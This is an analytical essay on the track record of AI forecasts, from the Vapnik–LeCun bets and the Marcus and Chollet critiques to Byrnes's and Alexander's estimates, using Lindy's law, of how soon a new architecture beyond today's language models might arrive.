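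In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 no one in his right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Hinton gave the year as 2005 when he showed the document in a lecture, while Neuron Makers gives 2000, but Vapnik lost on either date. In the late 1990s, banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, and credit card companies used networks to detect fraud. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a group of neural networks won a contest at the NIPS conference in 2003 to find the useful variables in a dataset. Also in 2003, Simard and colleagues set their record on handwritten digits with a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, much as LeCun had trained his before the bet.

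Hinton concluded that both men had been wrong. Each lost the bet he had proposed and won the other's. Vapnik was closer to being right than this result suggests, because support vector machines had taken over much of the research. He would probably have won a bet that most machine-learning researchers would drop neural networks by 2005.

### Hinton on radiologists, 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Marcus noted in 2022 that no radiologists had been replaced. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton then said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

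The narrower forecast did better. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists who used AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in a group of the same size without it. They also had 44% fewer scans to read. But the trial did not test AI working alone. Marcus pointed out that the systems of 2022 relied mostly on images and made little use of a patient's written history. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and decide which scans to order, so a program that reads images better still can't do their whole job.

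### Hinton on backpropagation, 2017

In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). He thought major progress would probably require entirely new methods, and that the future depended on a graduate student who distrusted everything he had said. Other scientists at the same conference disagreed. Two weeks later MIT Technology Review asked whether researchers had already got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, in which case progress might plateau.

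Large advances with backpropagation soon followed, which counts against this forecast. The transformer, which had appeared three months before the interview, and every major language model that followed were trained with backpropagation. Hinton's own alternative at the time, the capsule network, also used it. In 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which does not use backpropagation, but he tested it only on small problems.

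Hinton changed his mind. In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, he predicted that deep learning would eventually handle every task, but that it would still need some conceptual breakthroughs. By 2023 he thought backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's. He later told Vassilis Galanos, who interviewed him for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, that it was "deeply wrong" to say language models understood nothing.

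WPI, a university in Massachusetts, described Hinton's doubt in 2017 as being about whether backpropagation was close enough to how the brain works and whether it could keep advancing the technology. Backpropagation did keep advancing the technology, at least for the following nine years. It may well not be close enough to how the brain works, but that has not stopped progress.

### Marcus on symbols, 2018 to 2022

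In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its trouble with situations unlike its training examples. He argued that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed adding built-in knowledge, explicit reasoning, and internal models of people and things. Neither paper gave a deadline or described a result that would prove him wrong.

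The claims in his 2022 Nautilus essay were easier to check. Marcus defined symbol manipulation as using codes to stand for things and processing those codes with general rules, as in algebra. For example, the rule x = y + 2 works for any y, including numbers nobody has tried. He argued that neural networks only approximate such rules from examples, so they fail on cases that differ too much from those examples.

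He gave several kinds of evidence:

- **Common sense.** Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued that the person drank it and died.
- **Arithmetic.** Deep learning on its own still struggled with sums.
- **Scaling.** Studies of models larger than GPT-3 suggested that gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense were starting to falter.
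- **NetHack.** In a 2021 contest to play this dungeon game, the best symbolic program outscored the best neural network by about three to one. The game creates a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot memorise the map.

These were fair criticisms in March 2022, but the essay's forecast that scaling was close to its limit was wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Language models have since learned to do long calculations and prove new theorems. Marcus's point about truthfulness has held up better, since models still state false things with confidence. He was also right that a scaling law for next-word prediction does not guarantee progress in everything else.

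Whether the improvements refute his main claim, that AI needs symbols, depends on how one classifies the systems that made them.

### Chollet's puzzles, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test to show what deep learning lacked. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A program can become highly skilled at one task with enough practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

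His test, ARC, consists of 1,000 puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an input grid and the matching output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In a typical puzzle, the rule might be to fill closed shapes with yellow and leave open shapes empty. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old puzzles should help little.

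Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle ARC. He suggested searching for short programs that turn each input into its output. At first the results supported him. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and GPT-3 solved none.

ARC now has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

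| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Search over hand-written operations | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, early version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models | under 1% |
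| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The 2025 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025), and the first scores on the third test come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and reports Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

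People could solve every game in the third test when it came out. Eight months later, a model scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Without that setup the score was 70.3%, which shows how much the program around a model can affect its score.

The scores show that systems based on deep learning can do tasks like these. But Chollet was partly right about scaling. Between 2020 and 2024, enormous increases in the size and training of language models raised their score on the first test only from 0% to 5%. The jump came with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had also trained it on many of the public ARC puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that more computation alone would not have raised GPT-4's score to that level. He suspected that o3 was searching for a program written in ordinary words, which would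 make it a version of what he had recommended.

### LeCun against language models, 2022 to 2026

LeCun's criticism is different because he wants to keep neural networks and backpropagation. He would replace next-word prediction, and he thinks text contains too little information about the physical world.

In January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he thought no text explained this. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. A model can infer this fact from many related descriptions, even if no one has written it down.

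A second argument concerned errors. Suppose a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each token, and no mistake can be undone. The chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time were doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct. With e at 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument wrongly assumes that models can't recover from errors. Models can notice a mistake and correct it in later text, and current models often become more accurate when they write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

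LeCun still holds his main claim. He left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for his new company, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In July 2026 he said in Paris that language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 terabytes, roughly as much as the training text of a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it looks because much of the visual data nearly repeats what the eyes sent a moment earlier.

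#### World models, robots and driving

AMI Labs is working on world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. LeCun told Mitchell that such a model should not predict every pixel. A driver needs to know where other cars are going, but not how each leaf on a tree will move. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into a vector that can leave out such details, then predicts the next vector. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun describes this planning as a return to an idea from classical AI, except that the model of the world is learned.

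He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill a dishwasher without training. He told Mitchell that self-driving cars still do not exist, despite millions of hours of recordings of expert drivers. That is too strong, because Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025. But he is right about efficiency, because no company has trained a car to drive from 20 hours of practice, although the teenager also has 17 years of experience of how things move.

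LeCun's former group at Meta tested a similar division of learning in 2025. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, and succeeded in about 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that watching video helps a robot, but the tasks were simple. That year, Physical Intelligence built a robot controller on a model already trained on images and text, and its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen. So language models may be a useful starting point for robots after all.

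Others have made the same move as LeCun. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes companies founded by Fei-Fei Li and by Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models because he thought the fundamental research was over. Martin Hebert, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug. People are investing in these companies based on expectations that the robots have not yet met.

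### Whether today's systems count as a replacement

Critics and supporters can look at the same system and both claim to have been right. As far as outsiders know, the main differences from GPT-3 are these:

| Part | GPT-3, 2020 | Leading systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer, in some cases mixed with recurrent layers |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent with backpropagation | The same |
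| Training objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next token, then reinforcement learning |
| Before answering | No separate reasoning | Often thousands of tokens of reasoning |
| Outside programs | None | Web search, code interpreters and others |

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. Each right solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training weights each solution by how far its reward is from the average, so it makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely with a weight of 0.75 and those in the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%,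 with no change to the model's architecture.

LeCun deserves some credit for this success. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction from unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Developers now train language models in roughly that order. He also thought reinforcement learning would work only in games and simulations with relatively few possible actions, but it now works on language models, which have tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step.

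Marcus counts systems that use outside programs as hybrids. For example, when a model multiplies two long numbers by writing and running a line of code, an ordinary symbolic program does the multiplication. He argued in 2025 that such systems had vindicated his view. He also counts AlphaGo, and his case there is strong because explicit search contributed a great deal to how well it played. His case is weaker for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has built-in assumptions about three-dimensional space, but they are part of a neural network trained by backpropagation. By that standard, every convolutional network would also be a hybrid, because it has built-in assumptions about images.

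Supporters of scaling reply that a person with a calculator still uses the same brain. In their view, the network learned when to use the tool, and nobody had to build symbols into it.

The dispute mixes two claims. One is that an intelligent system has to manipulate symbols. This is still plausible, since a model that reasons step by step in words or code is doing something like this. The other is that engineers have to supply the symbolic machinery because a neural network cannot learn to manipulate symbols itself. The International Mathematical Olympiad was a good test of the second claim. In 2024 Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42 with systems that relied on formal languages and symbolic checking. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The models did not need a proof checker to find these proofs, though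 one is still valuable for catching mistakes.

Chollet's view that o3 carries out a kind of program search raises the same difficulty. If any successful chain of reasoning counts as program search, no result could show that program search was unnecessary.

### Forecasts not yet due

Marcus made a more testable forecast in May 2022, when he challenged Elon Musk to a bet. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

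- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose the bet if AI managed three of the tasks. Musk did not accept it. AI agents now write much longer programs and have formalised many difficult proofs, so the outcome may depend on how strictly a judge reads "reliably" and "any". Cooking looks the furthest off. The bet would test whether AI progresses as fast as Musk expected, but not whether deep learning needs symbols, because a hybrid system could also complete the tasks.

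LeCun made his most precise forecast in January 2025, when he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind, at least as the central component of an AI system. The wording is close to that of Vapnik's bet, which LeCun had witnessed thirty years before. LeCun's forecast would clearly be wrong if the leading AI systems of January 2030 still depended mainly on next-token prediction.

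A mixed system would be harder to judge because people could disagree about which part was central. A household robot, for example, might use a language model to understand a request and a world model to plan its movements. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely, for video-game generators as well as for planning systems like LeCun's, and Li calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI.

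## What the record implies for predictions that a new architecture is needed

Forecasts like LeCun's and Marcus's combine three claims: that a better design than today's language models exists, that human-level AI requires it, and that someone will find it soon. Each can be true without the next. A better design might exist but be unnecessary because language models reach human level first, and a necessary design might take another fifty years to find.

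The failed alternatives show that big improvements are rare among the ideas people have tried, but they don't rule out a better design. A large improvement was still available in 2017, when the transformer beat the LSTM, and children learn language from far fewer words than language models do.

Whether human-level AI requires a new design depends on how far language models can go, and what happened to expert systems or capsule networks is no evidence about that. In an interview reported in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said existing techniques might reach human level with some innovation, but he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

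The record is most relevant to predictions of when a new architecture will arrive, because it shows how many ideas people tried and how long the successful ones took. Even these predictions depend heavily on which attempts one counts.

### The argument that someone would have found it

A much stronger way of building AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, and thousands of capable people have been looking for one for decades. The argument is that someone would have found it by now if it were within reach.

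The strength of this argument depends on how thorough the search has been. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone initially sees a 50% chance that a much stronger paradigm is within reach. If past research had a 90% chance of finding such a paradigm, the failure to find one should lower the estimate to 9%. If past research had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

The search has been large but narrow. In 2015, for example, Jozefowicz and colleagues tried 10,000 designs, all of them recurrent networks. It would have been wrong to conclude from their result that no much better design for text was within reach, because the transformer was published two years later.

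### Byrnes's replies

In June 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, answered the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He predicts that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what people can, without human help. He expects a different paradigm to reach it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes first replies that people sometimes find simple ideas late. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes concedes that such delays are rare when there is a fortune to be made.

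Another of his examples, the nuclear chain reaction, is a different kind of case. He acknowledges in a footnote that it had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, and suggests that the next AI paradigm may also be waiting for some missing piece of understanding. That is possible, but then the new paradigm depends on another discovery rather than on a simple idea that everyone has overlooked, and nobody can say how far off that discovery is.

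Byrnes considers his second reply the strongest. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it starts with random connections and learns nearly everything. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome. Yet with this one design, which changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, humans invented farming, science and rockets. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but simulations based on them can do only toy tasks. Byrnes concludes that there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

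This is good evidence that a better algorithm exists, but it does little to show when one will be found, since the cortex was just as available for study in 1950. The brain's advantage may also be less general than this evidence suggests. Adam Marblestone, who used to work at DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world. Inborn tendencies that help a baby recognise faces, for example, would not help a program predict the shape of a protein.

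### What Byrnes's readers objected

One reader pointed out that several designs since the transformer match it without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scaling. Another replied that these designs all share the same overall approach, which could be the bottleneck.

Other readers accepted that a better algorithm exists but doubted that researchers would find it all at once. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful, so the cortex may combine many separate innovations. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, build something moderately capable, and need years to find the rest. One reply compared reproducing these innovations to copying a steam engine part by part. Engineers developed the engine gradually, but a copy may not run until the last part is in place.

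Another objection was that an early version of the new paradigm would probably need a lot of computation and work best combined with language models, so many people would see it coming. Byrnes instead expects that a small group could go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI within two years. The history of neural networks fits the objection better. AlexNet surprised most computer-vision researchers, but deep networks had set a speech-recognition record three years earlier, and ChatGPT came a decade after AlexNet.

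One sceptic argued that neuroscience is an old field that still has not found the brain's core algorithm, so there is no reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years. A commenter replied that falling computing costs were a reason to expect one. The commenter roughly estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. In mid-2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. If prices had fallen at the same rate over the previous decade, the run would have cost about $9 million in 2015.

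Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands, so these figures are only a guide. But for most of the past seventy years, nobody could test an idea at anything like this scale, which weakens the claim that researchers would already have found a stronger paradigm. The commenter still thought that, leaving language models aside, cheap computation and growing investment justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

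### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a valuable discovery can stay hidden for a long time. Anyone who proved the conjecture would win a million dollars and lasting fame, yet nobody had. He added that the proof might not be especially complicated, because many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

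In November 2026, seventeen months after his post, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hardly anyone had expected this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a forecasting site had projected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried the problem that summer and failed, but made progress on a related one. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

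The proof supports Byrnes on one point. More than 160 years of failure, including a failure three months before the proof, were poor evidence about when success would come. He chose the example in advance, so he could not have picked it to fit the outcome.

The claimed proof gives less support to the idea that the missing discovery is simple. Alpöge wrote that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report in which another number theorist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If so, nobody could have found this particular proof in 1950.

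Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof greatly, and they soon began to. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the original took about 17 million lines in the proof checker Lean, and that within five days a group at Anthropic had rewritten it in about 76,000. Even at that length, the proof is not a simple idea that everyone had missed.

The proof counts most clearly against another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and would not discover the next paradigm themselves. Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude then far outpaced him near the end. A system that can do this in mathematics may well be able to do more than assist in AI research.

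Mathematicians, however, knew exactly what statement they wanted to prove and could use Lean to check whether a proof was correct. Nobody has an exact description of the next paradigm, and the only way to check a candidate is to train it, preferably at several sizes.

### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), written in May, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, but disagrees with people who conclude that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about.

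He begins with a list of landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models:

- neural networks (1950s)
- networks with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer and language models based on it (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- models that reason step by step before answering (2024)

He then asks how far up this list AGI would have to branch off. Someone who agrees with LeCun might say it would branch off after deep learning but before the transformer, so AGI would need another advance as big as the transformer. Someone more sceptical might say it would need one as big as deep learning.

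To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. One way to derive it is to assume that today is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs. If t₀ years of the gap have passed and t years remain, the fraction that has passed is t₀/(t₀ + t), and it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years whenever the fraction is smaller than t₀/(t₀ + t), so

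P(wait longer than t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The median wait is the value of t for which t₀/(t₀ + t) = 1/2, which is t₀. The 25th percentile is the value for which it equals 3/4, which is t₀/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the median is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is a little over five.

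Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that it will arrive in the next three to five years. People who think language models will be enough expect AGI at about the same time.

The formula also gives the odds of long waits, which Alexander's post does not spell out. There is a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. This doesn't undermine his argument, because he only needs to show that an early arrival is too likely to ignore. But expecting a wait of several decades is also consistent with the formula.

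### Testing the assumptions

The formula uses only the time since the last breakthrough. We can test it on Alexander's own list. In 1976, multi-layer networks were nine years old, so the median forecast for the next landmark would have been 1985. The next one on the list came in 2010, a wait of 34 years. The formula gives a 21% probability (9/43) of waiting at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that the median is of little use for predicting when the next landmark will come.

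The list was also chosen with hindsight. It leaves out the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986, which would split the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 into gaps of 19 and 24 years. A similar list made in 1995 would probably have included expert systems, and one made in 2005 would probably have included support vector machines.

It is also unclear whether the formula predicts when someone will invent the next paradigm or when it will become dominant. AlexNet's design was about 14 years old when AlexNet won ImageNet, and attention was three years old when the transformer appeared. If the next paradigm follows this pattern, it may already be published, and most of the wait will be for someone to make it work at scale.

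Alexander expects this stage to be short. He writes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that a new paradigm could use the existing data centres almost immediately.

This is partly right, but a new paradigm may lack data as well as computers. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, told the publication Transformer that current ones were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", roughly where language models stood in 2019. These models need far more data to improve, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much harder to get than text. Some companies pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Designs that suit today's chips poorly, as capsule networks did, would face a further delay.

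Finally, Alexander assumes that one advance would be enough, but Hassabis spoke of one or two missing ideas. Suppose AGI needs two, and that such advances arrive at random at a steady rate, with a median wait of nine years for each. The chance of getting at least one within three years is then about 21%, close to Alexander's figure, while the chance of getting both is only about 2%.

### What to count

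The largest uncertainty is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases considered similar to the one in question. The table applies Alexander's formula to four kinds of event.

| Kind of event | Most recent case | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any landmark on Alexander's list | Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
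| An advance as big as the transformer | Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| An advance as big as deep learning | Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| A lasting replacement for neural networks | None since the perceptron, 1958 | 68 | 23 years | 68 years | 7% |

The same formula gives from 7% to 71%, depending on what kind of change one thinks AGI requires. Disagreement about timing therefore comes mostly from disagreement about what language models lack. LeCun wants to keep neural networks and backpropagation, so the second or third row fits his view. The last row fits the view that neural networks are the wrong approach altogether.

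The last row also depends on what counts as a replacement. Symbolic AI and support vector machines did displace neural networks, though neither lasted as the main general method. If every change in the dominant approach counts, there have been four since about 1970, 10 to 15 years apart. By that measure a new paradigm looks almost due, because deep learning has now been dominant for slightly longer than any earlier approach in that period.

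The record looks much worse when individual modifications are counted. In the 2026 retest by Zhao and colleagues, only one of 19 changes to the transformer both passed the strictest test at the smaller size and trained successfully at the larger one, and the improvement was small.

In mid-2025, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave a 75% chance that, by February 2026, a new kind of model would match GPT-4 with at most a tenth as many weights. The main reason was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million weights that had done very well on Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples.

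Readers of the forecast were much more doubtful. One put the chance at 10%, and a prediction market on a similar question stood at 12% and later at 9%. Readers pointed out that most designs don't scale and that this one had shown no language ability. One who had gone through the code thought the developers had probably trained it on the test puzzles' examples too. The forecaster was extrapolating from one striking result, which the readers judged against the many promising designs that had failed. As far as outsiders know, no such model has replaced the transformer since.

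A field can produce a major advance even if nearly all of its ideas fail. If only one proposal in 500 were a major advance, and researchers seriously tested 100 a year, the chance of at least one major advance in five years would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate, but they illustrate why the retests justify doubt about any particular new architecture, but much less doubt that some architecture will eventually succeed.

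### Neural networks as a counterexample

Neural networks are the best reason not to treat past failure as proof that an approach cannot work, because they had failed for decades. By 2009, 51 years after the perceptron, they had gone out of favour twice, and most computer vision researchers ignored them. The reasoning people now use against other approaches would have ruled out neural networks three years before AlexNet.

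The early case against neural networks even included theorems by Minsky and Papert, but these did not cover the kind of network that eventually succeeded. A failure is therefore evidence against a method only in the form people tested, with the data and computing power they had.

Supporters of other neglected approaches can take some encouragement from the revival of neural networks, but not too much, because it is the one case among many that people remember. Expert systems, support vector machines, graphical models, hierarchical temporal memory, capsule networks and neural Turing machines also disappointed their supporters, and none has returned as the leading general method. Judging by these seven cases, a revival is possible but unlikely, though the later approaches have had less time to recover than neural networks did.

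Neural networks also showed some early signs of their later success, because their lead in LeCun's tests on images of toys was much larger on the harder task. Similar evidence for a current alternative would be a better reason to expect it to succeed than the number of years it has been neglected.

### What has changed by 2026

Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already found the easy ideas. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

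The effect could be large. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017, and the formula applies to effort instead of calendar time. If the first three years contained one unit of effort, the next three contained two and the last three four, for a total of seven. The median forecast for the next advance is another seven units. The next three years will contain eight, so the median wait falls from nine years to less than three. But if ideas also become twice as hard to find every three years, the two effects cancel out and the median is nine years again.

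This calculation also assumes that the share of effort spent on improving the transformer is not growing. Much of the effort does go there, because that is where the profits are. Still, alternatives are no longer short of money. Besides LeCun's AMI Labs, *Transformer* describes Ineffable Intelligence. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion for it in April 2026. Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, raised another $1 billion, and Cameron's company raised $310 million.

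Nearly all of these are bets on new training methods and objectives for neural networks. Unreasonable Labs, the only company in the article that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. If investors are right about where to look, the next paradigm will be more like the transformer or deep learning, which were advances in neural networks, than like a replacement for them.

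The large labs are also looking for new architectures. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study them. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

AI itself could speed up the search. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making better AI. Parts of AI research are testable in this sense, since a program can measure a model's loss without human help. But at $200,000 a run, testing 1,000 ideas would cost $200 million, and results at one model size can be misleading about the next. AI systems that propose ideas a hundred times faster would help less if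 the number of training runs stayed the same.

As long as scaling keeps working, a new paradigm is less necessary and less likely to take over in the near term. Labs have less reason to risk money on a rival design, and any rival has to beat a baseline that keeps improving. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Alexander thinks that if scaling stalled, the labs would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress would then resume at its old pace. Earlier stalls lasted far longer. After enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s, deep learning took more than twenty years to take over, although neural networks and backpropagation were already available. Much of that delay came from a lack of data and computing power, which the labs now have in abundance, so a new stall would probably be shorter than twenty years,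 but a few months seems too optimistic. The labs might be able to pick the most promising candidates in that time, but MiniMax discovered the weaknesses of its mixed-attention design only after building larger models, and every new design has needed a period of tuning.
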